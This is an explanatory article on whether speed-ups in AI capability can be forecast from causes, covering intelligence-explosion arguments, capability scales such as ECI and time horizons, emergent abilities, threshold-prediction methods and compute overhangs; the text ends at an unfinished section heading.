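# Can acceleration in AI capabilities be predicted from principles?

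## What acceleration is, and what predicting it from principles means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become more capable year by year, with newer systems completing tasks at which older ones failed, though the pace has varied. An acceleration in AI capabilities is a rise in the rate at which a stated measure of capability improves, on a stated scale. Forecasters often draw a line through past results and extend it, so they detect an acceleration only after it has begun. Predicting acceleration from principles instead means working out from the causes of progress when it would speed up. Whether anyone can do this reliably is an open question, and much of the interest in it comes from the prospect that AI systems will take over the research that improves AI.

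Most of the systems discussed here are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by running the network on large amounts of data and correcting it little by little. Compute is the amount of calculation used for training, for experiments, or for running the finished system. Capability can rise because developers use more compute, obtain better data, or find better algorithms, which reach the same level with less compute.

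The statistician I. J. Good (1965) suggested in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that such progress might feed on itself. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good did not claim to know how the later machines would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine may improve its successor without setting off an explosion if improvements become harder to find as they accumulate, or if another input, such as compute, runs short.

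Speed matters for safety because the work that reduces risk takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that feedback from AI to AI research would probably speed up capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond. It would also widen the gap in capability between one released model and the next, which removes the chance to learn from the harms of moderately capable systems. None of this requires runaway growth. If progress were uniformly ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, and the frontier would advance by two and a half years of progress during a three-month safety evaluation.

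### How researchers measure capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its scores separate models only over a limited range of ability, because weak models all score near the bottom and strong ones near the top. Between these extremes, the score rises along an S-shaped curve. Models reach the ceiling of most benchmarks within years or even months, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to place many benchmarks and models on one scale.

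Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. The units are arbitrary, so an ECI score, like an IQ score, is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

The time horizon measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the model works for two hours. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, publishes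 current values for success rates of 50 and 80 per cent in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

These values are rough. METR (2026) puts the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent models that complete most of the tasks in the test. The horizon also varies by subject, and was 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on seeing the screen than for software.

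### A jump, a faster rate, and a rate that keeps rising

In everyday use, "acceleration" refers to events with quite different consequences. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year for two years and then gains 20 in the third. The figures below are invented.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
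| Lasting rise in the rate | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
| Rate that keeps rising | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 170 | 210 |

After the jump, progress returns to the old rate of 10 points a year, and every later level arrives one year early. If the rate rises once and stays higher, the lead over the old trend grows by 10 points each year. If the rate keeps rising, the yearly gain goes up, from 20 to 30 to 40 points.

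Strictly, a jump is not an acceleration, but the numbers up to year 3 are not enough to tell the series apart. Knowing the cause might make it possible. A new training method that every developer adopts once suggests a jump, while a loop in which each better model speeds up work on the next suggests a rate that keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth whose rate rises with the level of the technology while outside inputs, such as human labour and compute, stay fixed. This excludes a rate that rises only because companies buy more chips every year.

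A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so each doubling takes equally long. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage itself keeps rising without limit. For example, gains of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months take a quantity from 100 to 110, then 132, then about 172. Growth is singular when the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date in the mathematical model. This happens if one doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, because infinitely many doublings then fit into two years. The monthly pattern of 10, 20 and 30 per cent never reaches infinity at a finite date, however long it continues. Few if any researchers who use singular models expect a real infinity; they expect the model to stop fitting before that date.

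### Why the scale decides what looks like acceleration

In the table, a ten-point gain counts as the same amount of progress at 100 as at 150. Another scale could rank every system in the same order but give those two gains different sizes, so progress could be speeding up on one scale and not on the other.

Chess gives the simplest case. Under the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means odds of a hundred to one. The rating is thus the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds between them. A program that gains 100 rating points every year improves at a constant rate on the rating scale, but its strength grows by 78 per cent a year, or tenfold in four years. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, claims that chess programs have improved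 "only linearly" rest on the rating. The same games would support a claim of exponential progress if strength were the measure.

Ho and colleagues found a similar relation between their capability scores and time horizons. Let C be a model's score on their original scale, where GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The formula that fits the data is

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The fit gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 180 minutes for GPT-5. It is good but not exact (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). In their data, the best models gained about 0.55 units of C a year. That adds 3.69 × 0.55, or about 2.03, to the exponent each year, which multiplies the horizon by exp(2.03), or about 7.6. The horizon therefore doubles roughly every four months. A horizon of one hour becomes 7.6 hours after one year, 58 after two and 440 after three. Steady progress that plots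 as a straight line in C thus plots as a curve that steepens every year in hours. An acceleration in C would shorten the horizon's doubling time. If the yearly gain in C doubled to 1.1, the horizon would double roughly every two months instead of every four.

There is no agreement on which scale is closer to the truth. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of the problem with taking hours at face value. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined, which is hard to believe. The essay also criticises the ECI. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the spacing depends on the assumption that all benchmarks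 follow an S-curve of the same basic shape, and the data do not settle whether they do. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more favourable to time horizons, arguing that they estimate a quantity that exists outside the test.

Even a rise to infinity can depend on how capability is measured. If a system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity on some date, its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100 on that date. Taking logarithms does not remove the infinity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. METR's horizon is somewhat like a time between mistakes, so an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of task in the test. It would not show whether the system could learn continually or do creative work.

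Forecasters can address this problem by choosing a scale in advance and favoring claims that do not depend on it. The date when a system first passes a given level is the same on every scale that ranks systems in the same order. A speed-up expressed in time does not depend on the scale either. If one year brings progress that would otherwise have taken two, that is true whether progress is measured in points, hours or odds. Such a speed-up is hard to measure, though, because someone has to estimate how much progress would have happened without whatever caused the speed-up.

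### Extending a trend and reasoning from causes

A forecaster who extends a trend assumes that whatever produced the past rate will continue to produce it. Ho and colleagues extended the trend on their own scale and predicted a frontier score of around 4.4 for October 2028, but warned that the method ignores what drives the trend. They also fitted a line to the data up to September 2024 and found that its predictions for the following year were slightly low. This was probably because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was of this type. Ho and colleagues chose the date because it was the least favourable one for the method, so the test shows how extending a trend can fail but gives little evidence of how often it does.

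Cunningham and colleagues instead start from causes, describing how algorithms, AI capabilities and research effort affect one another. From this they derive a measurable condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is that each one-unit gain on the ECI must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9 per cent per unit since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with some independence. On that estimate, AI progress does not currently meet the condition, but the figure has been rising and they do not rule out that it will reach 15 per cent soon.

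The theory still relies on extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues propose to track the strength of the feedback over time and extrapolate when it might cross the threshold, so they extrapolate one of the causes rather than the outcome itself. This is an improvement if the cause changes before the outcome does, but it is not worthwhile if the cause is much harder to measure, as it is here. In a note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose".

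### What a prediction has to state

"AI progress will accelerate" is so vague that it can hardly turn out wrong. A usable prediction of the risk of acceleration specifies a measure and its scale, the size of the acceleration, the period, a probability, and the conditions it assumes. An invented example is that if training compute keeps growing at its present rate and no law restricts AI research, there is a 20 per cent probability that the highest ECI score rises at least twice as fast in 2028, and again in 2029, as it did on average over the two years before.

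The second year is needed because a one-year window would count a jump, such as the one in year 3 of the table, as an acceleration. The speed-up must also be larger than measurement error could produce. If horizons double every four months and a single estimate may be off by a factor of two, that estimate can place a model four months ahead of or behind its true position. A speed-up that brings models forward by a few weeks would be undetectable.

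By this standard, Good gives a condition, that an ultraintelligent machine exists, but no measure, size or date. His word "unquestionably" implies a probability of one. The 15 per cent threshold has a measure and conditions, but a forecaster would still have to add a date and a probability of crossing it.

The conditions are the easiest part of a forecast to leave out, but they change the overall risk. The 20 per cent in the invented example applies only if compute keeps growing and no law intervenes. If the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that both conditions hold, that case contributes 10 percentage points to the overall risk. Any remaining risk has to come from a separate estimate for the case in which compute growth slows or a law intervenes.

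## Abilities that appear suddenly as models are scaled up

As developers train larger models with more compute, some abilities seem to be missing from every model below a certain size and present in the models above it. A forecaster who extends the scores of the smaller models would predict continued failure. Someone who understood why such abilities appear might make better predictions, and researchers have tried several ways to gain that understanding.

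### Smooth loss and uneven abilities

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 80 per cent gives a loss of 0.22, and 95 per cent gives 0.05. Average loss over a large body of text falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). In the simplest case it follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws and have traced them over more than seven orders of magnitude.

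Scores on single tasks are less regular. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) contains the first catalogue of emergent abilities, defined as abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. A typical example is three-digit addition. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training compute, but the 13-billion-parameter version, trained with about 2 × 10²² operations, did far better. Google's LaMDA models reached the same point only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion clearly beat chance.

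When a model performs at chance, people can mistake a lack of scale for a flaw in its design. GPT-3 performed at chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even at its full size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed, so more scale was enough.

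Wei and colleagues thought the thresholds could change. Better training data, for example, might allow a smaller model to show the same ability. They also found that on six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models that still scored near chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that many readers nevertheless took emergent abilities as evidence against forecasting. That reading has become less accepted, partly because later work found that abilities track a model's loss more closely than its size, and often appear once the loss falls below a certain value. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether abilities appear suddenly at all.

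### Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes the best-known objection, arguing that the jump usually comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a 20-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole answer right 1.2 per cent of the time (0.8²⁰). At 95 per cent per token, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time.

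The table below adds an invented assumption, that every tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per token.

| Training compute | Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 60% |

The error rate falls at the same pace throughout, but the score in the last column stays near zero and then climbs. A short test makes the climb look even more sudden. On a test of 100 questions, a model whose true success rate is 1.2 per cent has a 31 per cent chance of getting none right, and would then look the same as a model with no ability.

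The argument also yields a way to forecast. Since the probability of a right token is exp(−loss), the chance of getting L tokens right in a row is

success = exp(−L × loss),

where the loss is the loss on the correct answers to this task. Success reaches about 37 per cent when the loss per token has fallen to 1/L. An answer of 20 tokens therefore becomes feasible at an error rate of about 5 per cent, and one of 200 tokens at about 0.5 per cent. A forecaster who can extrapolate the loss can work out roughly when the score will rise, even while it is still flat. The formula is only approximate, because errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.

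Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule can make abilities seem to appear suddenly. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately made small image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

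This is strong evidence that many published jumps reflect the scoring. The jumps can still matter, because for many purposes only complete success is useful. A program with one wrong symbol may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. For someone who needs the program, the rise from 1 to 36 per cent success is a real change in what the model can do, even if accuracy per token improved smoothly. The change is more gradual where people can use a partly correct answer or fix errors along the way. If a checker corrected half the errors of a model with 95 per cent accuracy per token, success on the 20-token answer would rise from 36 to 60 per cent without any improvement in the model.

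Some jumps also remain when the scoring gives partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) scored models on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by the probability they gave to the right answer. The scores still stayed flat before they rose.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found abrupt changes within single training runs. They studied Pythia, a family of public language models, at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size, each starting from different random values. In one task the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing varied from run to run. All ten runs learned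 the task at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

The jump came from a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the network draws on at each position. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the model from just before it, they recovered most of the ability. Two models of the same size can differ by luck, so a threshold in scale is better understood as the size at which success becomes likely. The result also suggests how loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly. If a model acquires thousands of small abilities abruptly but at different times, their sum can look like a smooth curve.

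### Predicting the threshold from weaker models

Researchers can extrapolate a smooth score only if they can find one. Snell and colleagues therefore asked whether they could predict the threshold for a task on which every available model still performs at chance. Their method relies on finetuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. They compared this with few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few worked examples in its input and gets no further training. Finetuned models began to succeed at a higher loss than prompted ones, so finetuning moves the threshold towards weaker models. More finetuning examples moved it further.

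To turn this shift into a forecast, the researchers take copies of a model from different stages of its training, which gives them a range of losses without training new models. They finetune each copy on varying numbers of examples and describe the scores by a line that is flat until the loss falls to a value E and then rises:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B.

Here B is the score at chance, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the point of emergence. The emergence law describes how E depends on D, the number of finetuning examples:

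E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

The researchers estimate all the constants together from the finetuned scores. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, which gives the loss at which models should start to succeed without finetuning.

They fitted the law to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model in the public OpenLLaMA family and checked it against the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). On all four, the prediction fell within 0.1 nats of the true threshold (nats are the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). They also tested how far ahead the method could predict by leaving out the more advanced copies. On MMLU, the first model to succeed had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model needed for a correct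 forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. If developers quadrupled their training compute every year, a hypothetical rate used here for illustration, the method would give about a year's warning for MMLU and less than six months for CommonsenseQA.

The result is impressive given that the ordinary scores contain almost no information here, but the leads are measured from the earliest successful forecast, and on GSM8K a later forecast with more data narrowly failed. The researchers also already knew the thresholds, and they compared different forms of the emergence law on the same four tasks, so these tasks are not a fully independent test of the form they preferred.

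An error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large error in compute. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models all scored near zero. They predicted emergence about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. On the LLaMA 2 scaling law, that meant a model with around 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). If 0.15 nats corresponds to a 4.6-fold increase in size, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to a nearly threefold error in size. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test the forecast on.

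For comparison, Snell and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI predicted a larger model's performance from models with a thousandth of its compute, on tasks where the smaller models' scores had already begun to rise. Forecasting is much easier once smaller models have some success at a task.

### Progress hidden inside the network

A flat score can also hide progress that is visible inside the network. The clearest case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly succeeds on them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied grokking in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. They worked out the algorithm the networks had learned, which converts addition into rotation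 about a circle.

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could define progress measures, which are quantities computed from inside the network that track how far the algorithm has formed. These measures show three phases of training, in which the network memorises the examples, gradually builds the part that performs the rotation, and then removes the memorising parts. The algorithm develops throughout the plateau that precedes the late jump in performance on new examples.

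This explains the jump but does not predict it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training. To predict the jump, they would have to know what to look for before the ability appears.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to forecast an ability whose precursor earlier research had identified. The ability, called induction, is to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed the last time. It depends on a component that forms earlier and attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random starting values, and raised an alarm when the component reached a set strength. The ability appeared a median of 975 training steps after the alarm, or about 15 per cent of the training up to that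 point. Prediction intervals based on half of the networks contained the step at which the ability appeared in all 15 of the others. A rule based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well by when the ability appeared, but gave only 50 steps of warning.

Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to new settings. It was right for all 10 networks with a wider design and for 9 of 10 in a different artificial language. It failed in a language he built to cause false alarms, where attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons. There the alarm went off in all 10 networks that could not acquire the ability. These false alarms disappeared when he also required an early sign in the network's behaviour. The lead of 975 steps was not constant either, since halving the learning rate (the size of each correction in training) more than doubled it. A ratio worked better than a fixed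 number of steps, and across 80 runs the alarm typically came 84 per cent of the way to the point where the ability appeared. If that held for a frontier model that gained the ability on the last day of a 90-day training run, the alarm would come on day 76.

Howe's work is a single-author preprint on very small networks, and a dangerous ability in a large model may have no known precursor. But he measures false alarms and fixes his predictions before collecting the data, as a warning system would require. The order in which abilities appear may be easier to forecast than their timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that this order is quite consistent across model families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, even when they were trained on different data. Developers could therefore list skills in the order models usually learn them and check whether a new model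 learns any of them earlier than usual.

### Thresholds derived from learning theory

The methods so far fit a rule to observations. A more ambitious approach derives the threshold from how networks learn. This approach had an early success with grokking, which one theory explains as a competition between two circuits (parts of the network that each have one function), one that memorises and one that generalises. The theory implied that a network that had learned the general rule would go back to memorising if it was trained further on too small a data set, and experiments confirmed this.

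Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, goes further and calculates how much data a network needs to generalise. He analyses networks with one hidden layer between input and output. At first the output layer fits the training examples using the hidden layer's random features, which amounts to memorisation. The remaining error signal then reaches the hidden layer and pushes each of its units towards a more useful feature. In his experiments this required weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, and without it the network never generalised. Training moves each unit uphill on a mathematical landscape whose peaks are the possible features. The peaks that correspond to the general rule remain in place when there is enough data, but with too little the landscape changes and the units can end up on peaks that correspond to memorisation.

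For modular addition with M numbers, there are M² possible sums. Tian proves that a random sample of the order of M log M sums is enough to preserve the general features. The share of sums needed is therefore proportional to (log M)/M, and should fall by about 36 per cent when M increases from 71 to 127. The theorem does not give the constant of proportionality, so it predicts how the threshold changes with M, but its absolute value has to be found by experiment. In Tian's experiments, accuracy on new sums jumped from almost zero to almost one close to the predicted threshold.

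*Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2026) derives a different kind of threshold, for networks that learn one task after another. It uses methods from statistical physics to calculate how earlier learning affects later learning. A few measures of how similar the tasks are predict much of the outcome. In networks with a separate output for each task, performance changes abruptly when the similarity falls below a certain level. The network then remembers the old task perfectly but fails completely to generalise on the new one. This threshold concerns the relation between tasks, so it does not predict what a larger model will be able to do, but it shows that researchers can calculate some sudden changes from quantities they can measure.

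### What the forecasts cover

These methods differ in how much a forecaster has to know beforehand and in how closely the test systems resemble frontier models.

| Work | What the forecaster needs | Systems in the tests | What the method predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | A task with finetuning examples | Language models with up to 13 billion parameters | The loss at which success begins |
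| Howe | A known precursor inside the network | Small networks trained for the purpose | The training step at which the ability appears |
| Tian | The mathematical structure of the task | Mainly networks with one hidden layer | The amount of data that is enough |
| Shan and colleagues | The data for both tasks | Deep, wide networks that learn tasks in sequence | When earlier learning blocks later learning |

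Frontier models differ greatly from these systems. In particular, the training of reasoning models relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. This is a problem for the emergence law, which is based on text-prediction loss being a sufficient measure of general ability. Rewards can make a model better at a task without lowering that loss, so two models with the same loss could have different thresholds. Snell and colleagues warn that their law may not carry over to models with a different architecture or training method. They also doubt that finetuning on one task will work as well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

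Even when the methods work, they predict a threshold only for a task that someone has already named. Turning that threshold into a date requires separate forecasts of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If an ability needs four times the compute of today's largest model, and algorithms stay the same, it will appear in one year if compute quadruples every year, or in two years if compute doubles every year. Better algorithms or data would make it appear sooner. Snell and colleagues compared two generations of OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training text. The newer generation passed the MMLU threshold earlier, and their method correctly predicted this.

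Forecasts leave out any ability that nobody has thought to test. Wei and colleagues pointed out that developers do not explicitly train models for few-shot tasks and probably do not know the full range of what their models can do. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping a long list of tasks that would matter and forecasting performance on each.

How much such a forecast helps predict acceleration also depends on which tasks it covers. A sudden jump on one task may hardly move an index that combines many benchmarks, but it could change the rate of progress if the task is part of AI research, such as finding the fault in a failed training run.

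## Jumps from new methods and unused resources

Capabilities can also jump without anyone training a larger model. If a resource such as compute has accumulated while another ingredient was missing, supplying that ingredient releases a large gain at once. AI researchers often call this an overhang, though they use the word in several senses. *Hardware overhang*, a page from the AI futures research group AI Impacts, applies it to a world with enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has the software. A participant in *Taboo compute overhang*, a LessWrong discussion, asked friends what the term meant and got conflicting answers.

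### How an overhang produces a jump

An overhang requires a stock of a resource and a missing ingredient that is the only thing keeping people from using it. It produces a jump only if people use the stock quickly once they have the ingredient. Suppose the compute available for one kind of training doubles every year, but developers can use only one unit of it until somebody invents a new method in year 3.

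| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute available | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Compute used, quick release | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Compute used, if use can at most quadruple each year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Compute used, if a data shortage limits it to 2 units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a quick release, usable compute rises eightfold at once and then resumes doubling. A slower release spreads the same gain over two years of faster growth. If data are also short, the new method achieves little because the lack of data still limits progress.

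The size of the jump depends on when the new method arrives. If the stock of compute grows by a factor of g each year and goes unused for T years, the method multiplies usable compute by g^T. In the example, that is 2³ = 8, but it would be 2⁵ = 32 if the method arrived in year 5.

Chess shows that a large stock of unused computing power does not always lead to a jump. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang*, today's Stockfish program reaches the same rating on a PC processor from 1994. Ordinary computers of the time could have played at that level if anyone had known the right algorithms. Yet AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies last substantially updated in 2020, records no jump worth more than ten years of progress in the ratings of the best chess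 programs between 1984 and 2018. Programmers improved the algorithms gradually, so they never put all the unused computing power to use at once.

An overhang could also build up if a law stopped AI training for some years while chips kept improving. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports that a search through several hundred graphs found no good example of a pause with an outside cause followed by rapid catching up. The closest case was land speed records, which stalled when the Second World War began, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. The records rose steeply for two years after the first jet car set one in 1963, but did not quite return to the old trend. Such cases may be rare because a pause also slows the growth of the stock of unused resources. AI developers are a major market for advanced chips, so chip makers would have less reason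 to improve them during a pause.

### Gains without retraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to measure how much capability developers can add to a finished model. It reviewed post-training enhancements, such as better prompts, access to tools, and scaffolds (programs that organise a model's work and pass information between copies of it). Some of these need fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

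To compare enhancements across different tests, they calculated a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and an unenhanced model of the same kind would need an estimated compute C′ to reach that score, the gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

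| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, maths and questions about time | Unchanged |
| Prompt to think step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times |
| Verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths benchmark | 200 times |
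| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other language tests | Unchanged |

These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and many of the values are lower bounds from published comparisons. Each figure applies only to particular tests, whereas extra training compute tends to help with almost everything. Forecasters also could not multiply the gains together, because nobody had measured how much they overlapped.

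More recent studies mostly report accuracy or cost, so their results do not convert directly into equivalent compute. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a case where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of a set of software problems with light support and 62.2 per cent with heavier support. The difference can be as large for current models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra's best score on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games was 62.7 per cent with a standard harness (the program that connects a model to a test) and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

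OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains a similar gain in an earlier model. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed long histories, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products, so customers had access to the underlying ability before the benchmark score jumped.

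Scaffolds may also matter less once developers have trained models to work without them. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared kinds of support for AI agents that build machine-learning systems, keeping the model, hardware and time fixed. Letting the model read files and run code itself made by far the largest difference. Elaborate search procedures and teams of agents produced no statistically significant further gain, though hand-designed workflows may still help weaker models.

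Extra computation when a model answers does not always help either. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five low-cost models on programming problems. Writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the public examples improved four models' results and harmed none. Writing three and asking the model to choose lowered average accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, because the choosing step sometimes returned nothing. Keeping the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points.

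### The reasoning models of 2024

The best ECI score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 135.9 in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's step-by-step reasoning, which also let it benefit from more computation per question.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the gain from these models as an equivalent increase in training compute. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much compute would have been needed to match o1. On GPQA diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. A comparison of two Claude models gave a central estimate of about 10 times, with a plausible range of 1 to 100.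 In that comparison, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Around a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

The case fits the overhang principle fairly well. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that the reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores similar to o1's, cost about $1 million, or a fifth of the cost of pre-training its base model. Large developers could easily afford that, so what they had lacked was a method that worked. Unused resources were also put to use quickly. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, OpenAI says it trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, only four months after o1's release.

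In December 2023, nine months before the preview of o1, Davidson and colleagues predicted that cheap enhancements would keep improving frontier models. They had seen researchers combine enhancements successfully and improve on earlier versions. Their examples included step-by-step prompts, verifiers trained on feedback about each step, and models trained on their own correct solutions to programming puzzles, all of which resemble parts of reasoning training. They also cited earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson on improving performance by using more compute for each answer. They did not predict a date, and they said it was an open question how much combining enhancements would improve performance in total.

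A forecaster could not have used the overhang principle to predict when o1 would arrive. The compute to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost an estimated $50 million, so a $1 million reasoning run was affordable at least 18 months before o1. The forecaster could have concluded that compute was no longer the obstacle, but could not have known how long researchers would take to find the method. The earliest possible date is also uncertain, because many enhancements work only on sufficiently capable models, and nobody knew how capable a model had to be for this method to work.

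### How often past technologies jumped

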